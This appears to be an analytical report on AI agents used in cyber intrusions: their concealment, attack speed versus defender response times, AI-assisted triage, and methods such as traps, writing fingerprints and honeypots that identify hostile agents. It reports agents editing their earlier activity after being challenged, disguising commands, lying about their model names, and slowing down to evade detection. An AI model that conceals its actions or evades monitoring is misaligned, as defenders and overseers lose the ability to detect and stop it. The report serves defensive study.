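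Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol similar evasion scores, which suggests that better hacking does not automatically bring better concealment. The agents in the June trial of AI defenders didn't try to hide, but they used an older model and were told to imitate a stealthy group, which is not quite the same as being told to avoid discovery.

Agents can be careful when they have a reason to be. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents made a destructive request to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulated the result. They were being careful about damage, not necessarily about discovery, but this could still make them harder to detect because damage is one reason people investigate. OpenAI recognised the compromise of its package store only after the agents had crashed it.

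Other agents have tried to conceal what they did. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it in public. METR (2026) found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated from the OpenAI incident. These agents were capable of deception in particular situations, but staying quiet for a whole intrusion would require more than that.

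Under the independent model, an agent that took a tenth as many actions as the Hugging Face agents would have a 16 per cent chance of being noticed, instead of 83 per cent. But the Hugging Face agents got in by trying a great many routes, and a tenth as many attempts might not have been enough. Telling an agent to be careful would therefore help it most if it was already good at choosing what to try.

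The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to complete tests and had little reason to hide from a stranger's security team. Criminals and spies do have a reason to hide, but the agents that attackers ran between July and September 2026 still wrote headings and explanations into their scripts, either because the attackers hadn't noticed or because the notes hadn't yet caused them any problems.

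## Does an agent's speed help defenders or defeat them?

A faster agent triggers its first alert sooner but leaves defenders less time to act on it. Its speed helps only defenders who can respond before it finishes, and many security teams are already too slow to stop the quickest human criminals.

### How fast human intruders already are

Criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from first access to another system, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). This interval is called breakout time. Criminals were 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The figure excludes state spies, and reaching a second system is usually only an early step in an attack.

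Breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine, doesn't measure thefts that never need one. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group deceived employees by phone, and the accounts it took over gave it direct access to the company's online applications.

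Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the first access and this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is the time to hand over access, not to hack a network. The handover is now almost automatic because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, and the second group can use them whenever it likes. An alert about minor malicious software may now be the only warning before a serious attack, so Mandiant advises defenders to treat it as urgent.

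Known agents are not obviously faster than people by these standards. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. That is quicker than the roughly three days thieves typically took to get data out in Sophos's cases, but far slower than the quickest human thefts. Agents perform many more actions per hour than a person can, but so many fail that their progress is not proportionally faster.

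### When the pace gives an intruder away

Activity faster than any person could manage is a useful warning sign. It helped Anthropic detect the 2025 espionage campaign, which peaked at several operations a second. CrowdStrike describes a more extreme case from May 2026, in which an intruder used a stolen cloud account to run AI models at the victim's expense. The intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second. Automatic limits then cut off most of the traffic, probably before any analyst could have read an alert.

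Ordinary software can also send thousands of requests a second, so a high rate shows only that a program is sending them. CrowdStrike (2026) says its threat hunters now receive 2.5 times as many leads from AI agent activity as from manual activity, and that this makes hostile behaviour harder to pick out. Customers' own agents presumably trigger many of those leads, so the figure doesn't measure attacks.

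The warning can also arrive late. In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, log entries for two detection rules appeared after median delays of 8 to 24 minutes. With a 24-minute delay, most of an average breakout time would pass before an analyst had anything to read.

### How long security teams take

In a survey of 250 security staff and managers, alerts waited a median of 23 minutes before an analyst picked them up, and a thorough investigation then took a median of about 45 minutes (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). The averages were longer, at 55 and 75 minutes. An average criminal would therefore have reached a second machine before an analyst opened the average alert.

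Kohgadai works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for security teams, and the survey relies on respondents' own estimates. It covers all alerts, whereas a good team should reach the most serious ones sooner. Teams also never investigate some alerts.

There is much less evidence on containment time, which is how long it takes to cut off an intruder's access. Crowley found that security teams most often report the number of incidents they handled, a measure named by 70 per cent of respondents, and recommends reporting the time from detection to containment instead. IBM's average of 64 days to contain a breach covers large breaches and includes much more than first cutting off access. Individual cases vary. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert on a Tuesday morning, while OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents on a Sunday.

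### The race to the goal

Suppose an intruder needs g hours to reach its goal, the first useful alert comes after a hours, and defenders take r hours to triage, investigate and contain. They stop the intruder in time if

a + r < g

An intruder might need 10 hours, about as long as the shortest of Claude's runs, and trigger an alert after 3. If the security team takes 1 hour to respond on a weekday, it contains the intruder at hour 4, with 6 hours to spare. If it takes 40 hours at a weekend, because nobody looks until Monday, it contains the intruder at hour 43, which is 33 hours after the intruder finished.

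A published average or median response time can be a poor guide to how often a team stops an intruder. If intrusions begin on random days, this team stops the intruder five times in seven, or 71 per cent of the time. Its average response time is (5 × 1 + 2 × 40) ÷ 7, or about 12 hours, which suggests that it usually fails, while its median of 1 hour suggests that it always succeeds.

Criminals launch ransomware outside business hours somewhat more often than chance would predict. Sophos found that 88 per cent of launches came outside those hours. Random timing would give 70 per cent, because a working week of 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, covers only 50 of the week's 168 hours. The launches were spread almost evenly over the seven days, so weekday nights matter as much as weekends.

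Now suppose an agent takes exactly the same steps at a different pace. If it works k times as fast, the alert and the goal both come k times sooner, and the time left for a response becomes

(g − a) ÷ k

| Agent's pace | First alert | Goal reached | Time left to respond | Weekday team (1 hour) | Weekend team (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 30 hours | 100 hours | 70 hours | In time | In time |
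| Original | 3 hours | 10 hours | 7 hours | In time | Too late |
| Ten times | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 42 minutes | Too late | Too late |

At ten times the pace, the alert comes 2 hours and 42 minutes earlier, but the weekday team no longer stops the intruder in time. Against the original intruder, the most useful improvement is weekend cover that responds in under 7 hours. Cutting the weekday response from an hour to 30 minutes would make no difference against that intruder, but it would let the weekday team stop the faster agent.

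No team of people can respond fast enough to stop an agent that needs only a few minutes, so defenders have to let software isolate machines and block accounts by itself. The product that Prinos and Brush tested can do this, but it did so erratically. Detecting an attacker also doesn't ensure that defenders can stop it. In the June trial, AI defenders usually detected the attacker on the company network, but the attacker still won every run there.

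The table applies only if an alert appears and somebody recognises what it means. In many intrusions that doesn't happen, and then the agent's speed makes no difference.

### Why a falling dwell time can be bad news

A short dwell time can mean either that the defenders found the attacker quickly or that the attacker worked quickly, because a ransom note also ends the dwell time.

Suppose there are 100 intrusions that defenders would each find on day 14. The attackers plan to encrypt the victims' files and demand a ransom on day 20, so the defenders stop all of them, and the median dwell time is 14 days. The next year, every attacker uses an agent that encrypts the files and delivers the ransom note in one day. The median falls to 1 day, which could be mistaken for better defense even though all 100 victims have lost their files.

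If only 40 of the 100 attackers had switched to agents, the published median would have stayed at 14 days, even though 40 organisations would have suffered an attack that they previously avoided.

Real data contain a milder version of this problem. Sophos credits both faster attackers and faster defenders for its 3-day median dwell time, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Intruders first tried to reach the Windows directory after a median of 3.4 hours, compared with the 11 hours SecurityBrief UK gave for the previous edition. The time between that attempt and detection rose by 16 per cent, so defenders got slower on that measure even as Sophos described the overall dwell time as falling. A much better measure would be the share of intrusions that defenders contain before the attacker reaches the goal, but none of the large breach series reports it.

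### Does AI speed up the response?

AI probably shortens investigations, but independent measurements are few and the gains are smaller than the marketing suggests. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the researchers built for a university's SOC. The assistant gathers evidence and drafts a report, and an analyst makes the decision. The three analysts who used it most had median ticket-closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and the researchers estimate that it saved them 30 to 50 per cent of their time.

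That estimate is fairly uncertain because the analysts guessed how long the work took without the assistant and chose which of their tickets to give it. The slowest of the three analysts had guessed 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it isn't clear that this analyst saved any time. But the recorded times include interruptions, which make the assistant look slower than it was.

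*ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a user study in which AI suggestions cut non-experts' time to validate an alert by 24 per cent, while their accuracy rose by 21 per cent.

The best-designed trial comes from a vendor. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own product on 167 security analysts, who sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and about 12 per cent of the emails are malicious. It falls to 3.1 if 20 per cent are malicious, the agent misses a fifth of those, and a fifth of the emails it flags are harmless. If 30 per cent are malicious, it is between 2.0 and 2.6.

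About four fifths of the gain came from having analysts read only the emails that the agent judged malicious. The average time per email didn't change significantly, and analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53 per cent longer on the malicious ones. The agent's sorting can still help defenders respond sooner, because moving a real attack to the front of the queue cuts the wait, which speeding up each investigation doesn't do. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email in the trial, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working without it.

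Other vendor evidence is weaker. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* that organisations using Microsoft's assistant resolved incidents 30 per cent faster, but they acknowledge that they can't show the assistant was the cause. In Kohgadai's survey, AI users reported cutting investigation time by about a third on average. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) says 97 per cent of 500 security professionals reported positive outcomes, but that figure measures satisfaction rather than speed.

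Even if Kohgadai's one-third saving is accurate, it shortens only the investigation. The average investigation would fall from 75 minutes to 50, but the alert would still wait 55 minutes first. The total would fall by 19 per cent, from 130 minutes to 105.

Speed does not help a defender's AI if it dismisses a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI investigator on 1,247 alerts. Every design dismissed at least 40 per cent of the alerts that belonged to an attack. They often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3 per cent when they found something. Asking the AI to check its own work made the results worse. One design, for example, corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79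 right ones to wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate AI agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge it. It missed only 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and raised about a dozen false alarms. But they designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of websites. It might do much worse against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

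The result for the five common designs is also somewhat dated, because they all ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. *SIR-Bench* reports that a different agent did much better, recognising 97.1 per cent of true attacks. The new system also ran on GPT-4.1, so much of the difference probably comes from how a developer organises the investigation rather than from the model.

Few organisations let AI handle alerts entirely by itself. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57 per cent require a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. Only 43 per cent let the AI contain a threat or take any other action by itself, and most of those restrict it to low-risk actions. If an AI investigates an alert in two minutes on a Saturday but then waits until Monday for approval, the weekend response time is still roughly 40 hours. Hugging Face's triage system had a similar weakness, since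 it identified the attack but didn't page anyone.

### If an agent slows down

An agent could also work slowly on purpose. Mandiant already sees both approaches among human intruders, with criminals pursuing speed and spies trying to stay as long as possible. If an agent worked slowly, defenders couldn't detect it by its unusual pace, and it could keep failed logins below the number that triggers an alert.

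But a slower pace would give defenders much longer to respond. In the table, even the weekend team stops the agent working at one tenth of the original pace, provided that it triggers an alert. If the 10-hour agent triggers an alert 90 per cent of the time, the team stops it in 0.9 × 5/7, or about 64 per cent, of intrusions. The slower agent escapes more often only if its chance of triggering an alert is below 64 per cent. Defenders can make it harder for the agent to stay below that level by counting failures over days as well as minutes.

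Slow intruders are also more exposed to threat hunting. A weekly search has about a 6 per cent chance (10 hours out of 168) of falling within a 10-hour intrusion, but about 17 weekly searches would fall within a 122-day intrusion, the median for spies in Mandiant's cases. In Kohgadai's survey, 49 per cent of teams hunt at least weekly, and 38 per cent of all respondents said a hunt had uncovered malicious activity that their tools had missed.

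## Can defenders tell a hostile agent from a person or from ordinary automation?

When an AI agent enters a trap built to identify it, researchers can now name the model behind it about nine times in ten. Picking out one hostile agent among the staff, scripts and legitimate agents on a company network is much harder. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless sessions could still raise thousands of false alarms for each real case.

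Defenders can expel an intruder without knowing whether it is a person or a program, so the distinction matters more for what they do afterwards.

An analyst who knows that the intruder is an agent can prepare for its likely next steps. *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks*, by the security company ReliaQuest, advises defenders to expect more variants of the same lure, servers that change faster, and code that looks clean but is often shallow. One sign rarely proves that an attacker used AI, so analysts have to look for several together. ReliaQuest also expects attackers to remove the obvious signs as they learn about them.

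Recognizing an agent's work also helps trace who ran it, but often isn't enough to identify them. In September 2026, volunteers searched public websites for posts by AI agents, using clues such as the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. They had not traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company, and much of what they found is unconfirmed.

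Hostile agents are hardest to identify in companies that already run their own agents, because finding an agent there is no reason for suspicion. Sophos describes a harmless agent that tried to download the Python programming language from its official website, using a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. When security software blocked it, the agent tried several variations and then a different tool. Switching methods after a block is a classic sign of a live intruder, but Sophos says harmless agents now do it routinely.

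Some legitimate agents also try to pass as people. Staufer and colleagues (2026), cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, found that 6 of the 30 agents they studied tried to imitate human web traffic.

### Programs that behave the same way

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) argue that no detector can rely on behaviour alone to reliably find the AI agents that employees run on a company's Windows computers without approval. Most of these employees mean no harm, but the company can't manage agents it doesn't know about.

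They describe what a defender can observe of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and how many connections it makes, and when. ι(p) is identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must reach the same verdict on both:

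f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and an ordinary script look the same to a detector, it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. Such pairs are easy to construct. For example, if an agent keeps contacting a model and runs commands on the computer, replacing the model with an online index of software packages gives a normal automation script with the same behaviour.

The argument is sound, but it is true almost by definition, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Its practical importance depends on how closely real scripts resemble real agents, and Canale and Soulis concede that the two differ in ways a better detector could use. A model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, which leaves a pattern in the size and timing of network traffic, and an agent may issue its next command just as an answer ends. Their definition of behaviour includes both of these signs, but they did not test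 whether either would reveal an agent.

Timing seems to carry useful information. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used the actions and timings that a website can record to identify which of 14 models was driving a web-browsing agent.

Canale and Soulis compared their own program, Agent Detector, with three simpler methods on one laptop.

| Method | What it looks for | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
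|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Known AI tools | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | A script with a secure web connection that also runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | Any program that does the same | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Behaviour combined with the identity of the service contacted, plus settings and installed software | 12 | 0 |

The test used imitation agents, and three of the harmless programs exactly matched agents in it. Both behaviour rules flagged all three of those programs, as well as a routine software package installation.

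Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after it made mistakes on some of the same cases. It also detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. In the test, the program scanned for each agent within seconds of its start, but in normal use it scans once an hour. To identify model providers that share internet addresses with other services, it relies on a temporary record of names that expires within one to five minutes. It detected an agent with intermittent connections in 15 of 40 scans. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

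This method suits a company that wants to find agents running on its own computers. It would help less against an outside attacker, whose agent often runs on other machines. In that case, the victim's computers never contact a model, and the victim sees only the agent's logins, commands and requests.

### Traps that identify the model

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify attacking agents from that kind of evidence. They built decoy services in which an agent has to reveal something about itself to get what it is looking for. One is a fake server that appears to hold credentials for electricity substations. To obtain them, a visitor must state which AI model it is using and write several maintenance notes.

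Agents often give a false name first, usually a retired model's. Across three traps, 32 per cent of runs included at least one false name. One agent running Grok-4.6 gave 41 different names in one run, not counting variant spellings. Pasquini and colleagues therefore take the first properly formed name that isn't on a list of common false ones. This rule was right in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent for taking the first name.

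If there is no valid name, they turn to the agent's writing. They break the text into sequences of two to five characters, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and average the results into a fingerprint f. Each known model m has its own average fingerprint, T_m, and μ is the average of all the stored examples. The method picks the model with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

In other words, it picks the known model whose writing departs from the average in the most similar way.

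The main tests used 15 models, four harnesses and seven kinds of attack, including one in which the agent had to avoid being noticed. The table gives the results for the two traps that collected writing. The last two columns show the results when the researchers built the fingerprints without examples from one kind of attack or one harness.

| Evidence | Familiar attacks and harnesses | Unfamiliar kind of attack | Unfamiliar harness |
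|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88–90% | 88–90% | 88–90% |
| Writing only | 45–54% | 36–54% | 41–51% |
| Name, or writing if there is no valid name | 91–92% | 91–92% | 90–92% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right 7 per cent of the time, so the writing does help identify the model. But most of the accuracy comes from agents stating their own names. When the researchers told six of the models to lie about their names, the agents gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95 per cent to 8 per cent.

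Identification from writing held up much better, with accuracy falling only from 81 per cent to 77. This test covered fewer models and a single kind of attack, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. When the researchers ignored stated names for which they had no writing samples, the combined accuracy rose to 79 per cent, but this worked because all the false names belonged to models outside the set of 15.

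The method that identifies models by their writing always chooses the closest known model, so it will misidentify a new one until someone adds a few samples from it. A new model can still be identified if the agent states the model's name. In a small trial on the internet, one trap identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the tests.

Another trap identifies the harness by checking how it hides passwords from the model, how long it waits for a slow command, and whether it runs several commands at once. It identified the correct harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs. Its rules are based on the default settings of about twenty harnesses, so it can sometimes identify one that has never attacked it. Changing those settings would probably make these rules give wrong results, but Pasquini and colleagues don't report testing this.

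Accuracy also depends on how varied the test is. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier system, Trace (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026), which identified the model family in 98 per cent of sessions from typed commands alone. But that test used only seven models and one attack scenario.

None of these figures measures how well defenders can tell an agent from a person, because every attacker in the *Say Shibboleth* tests was an agent. The results are more useful for tracing an attack. A victim who knows which model was used may know which provider to contact, and the provider might then find the customer. The victim would have no provider to contact if the attacker ran an open model privately.

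### Three confirmed agents in 21 million attempts

These traps are a kind of honeypot, a decoy such as a fake server, file or password. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect decoys inside a network to cause almost no false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. A company could also put decoys outside the area where its own agents are supposed to work, so that any agent that touched one would have overstepped its task.

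A decoy can reveal an intruder without showing whether it is an agent, because people fall for decoys too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues in which all 120 professional attackers interacted with decoys on a network, even those who had been told to expect them.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a decoy service on the open internet, tests for AI agents by displaying text that tells visitors to run an unusual command. Ordinary attack software doesn't read the text and a person is unlikely to obey it, but an AI model might. Palisade counts a visitor that obeys as a potential agent, and as a confirmed one if it also replies much faster than a person would.

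Reworr and Volkov (2024) published early results in a paper also called *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the newest count, which is for early 2026.

| Count | Attempts to connect | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early results, from Reworr and Volkov | 813,202 | 6 | – |
| December 2025, from Palisade Research | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues | More than 21 million | 14 | 3 |

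Palisade recorded more than four million further attempts after the December count but found no new agents. The count of 14 agents may itself be too high, because Palisade's page links them to only seven internet addresses. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since a single address made 156,368 of them.

Agents are so rare in this traffic that even a tiny error rate could make the count unreliable. A test that wrongly labelled one attempt in a million as an agent would produce 21 false agents, more than the 14 potential ones. This is a good reason to require a second test before calling an agent confirmed.

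The honeypot could also be missing many agents. It mostly attracts indiscriminate scanning of low-value targets, and its newest figures predate the campaigns that Unit 42 tracked between July and September 2026. Newer models are better at recognising planted instructions. When Pasquini and colleagues tried a published set of instructions on five models, none gave its real name in 30 runs, whereas the ordinary-looking request in their own trap got the real name in 14 of 15. The agents still responded to the published instructions 27 times, so planted text may reveal that a visitor is an agent even when it can't reveal which one.

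Reply speed is an imperfect test too, because many attacks, including the 2025 espionage campaign, involve both a person and an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at important decisions could expose the person. They also warn that an attacker could slow an agent down to make it look human.

### One real case among 3,650 false alarms

Suppose a company has 10,000 automated sessions a day, from scripts, backup software and its own agents, and one hostile agent session a year. Its detector catches 99 per cent of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The number of false alarms in a year is

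10,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 3,650

The detector also raises an average of 0.99 real alarms a year. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3,650) ≈ 0.00027

or about 1 in 3,700.

Even ten false alarms a day, a small number for a team that already receives thousands of alerts, would take an analyst seven and a half hours to investigate thoroughly, based on the median of about 45 minutes per investigation in Kohgadai's survey. The analyst would have to do this every day of the year to find one hostile session, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the real one arrived. Improving the detector to catch every hostile session would make almost no difference to this problem.

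Proving that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1 per cent is also hard. Agent Detector flagged none of nine harmless programs, but a detector that wrongly flags 28 per cent of harmless programs would also flag none of nine about one time in twenty. Testers would need about 3,000 varied harmless sessions without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

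Defenders would have fewer sessions to judge if legitimate agents were registered. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are lasting credentials that other systems can verify. An identifier would state who is responsible for the agent and what it may do, and a registry would cancel the identifier if someone compromised the agent. In their example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts requesting the patient's old records. The insurer's security team sees that this is outside the agent's declared task, blocks it and calls the hospital.

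The table uses invented values to show how much such measures could help. In this example, identifiers let the company rule out 95 per cent of harmless sessions, and a second check confirms 90 per cent of real alarms but also 1 per cent of false ones.

| Method | False alarms a year | Share of hostile sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 3,650 | 99% |
| With agent identifiers | 183 | 99% |
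| With a second check | 37 | 89% |
| With both | 2 | 89% |

These results are optimistic. An unusual backup script might trigger both checks for the same reason, so the second check could remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. The results in the rows with identifiers also depend on the hostile agent not having a valid one. An attacker could steal an identifier or take over a registered agent, so the company would still have to compare what registered agents do with what they are allowed to do.

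Attackers who run their own models are unlikely to register them, but many harmless programs will lack identifiers too. Defenders can therefore treat a missing identifier as a reason to look more closely, but it proves little. Identifiers also work poorly for agents that use an ordinary web browser, because their sessions can look just like a person's. Dozens of incompatible identifier systems are emerging, and defenders would gain little until many agents used a system that defenders could read. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with critical infrastructure, particularly healthcare and finance, where regulators could require identifiers.

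The false-alarm problem is less severe when an attacker uses many agents at once, as happened at Hugging Face. If the company in the example had 50 hostile sessions in one day, its detector would raise about 60 alarms instead of the usual 10. A large software update might cause a similar jump, but investigating one unusual day takes much less work than investigating 3,650 separate alarms a year. A single agent that opened one session would not cause a jump like this.
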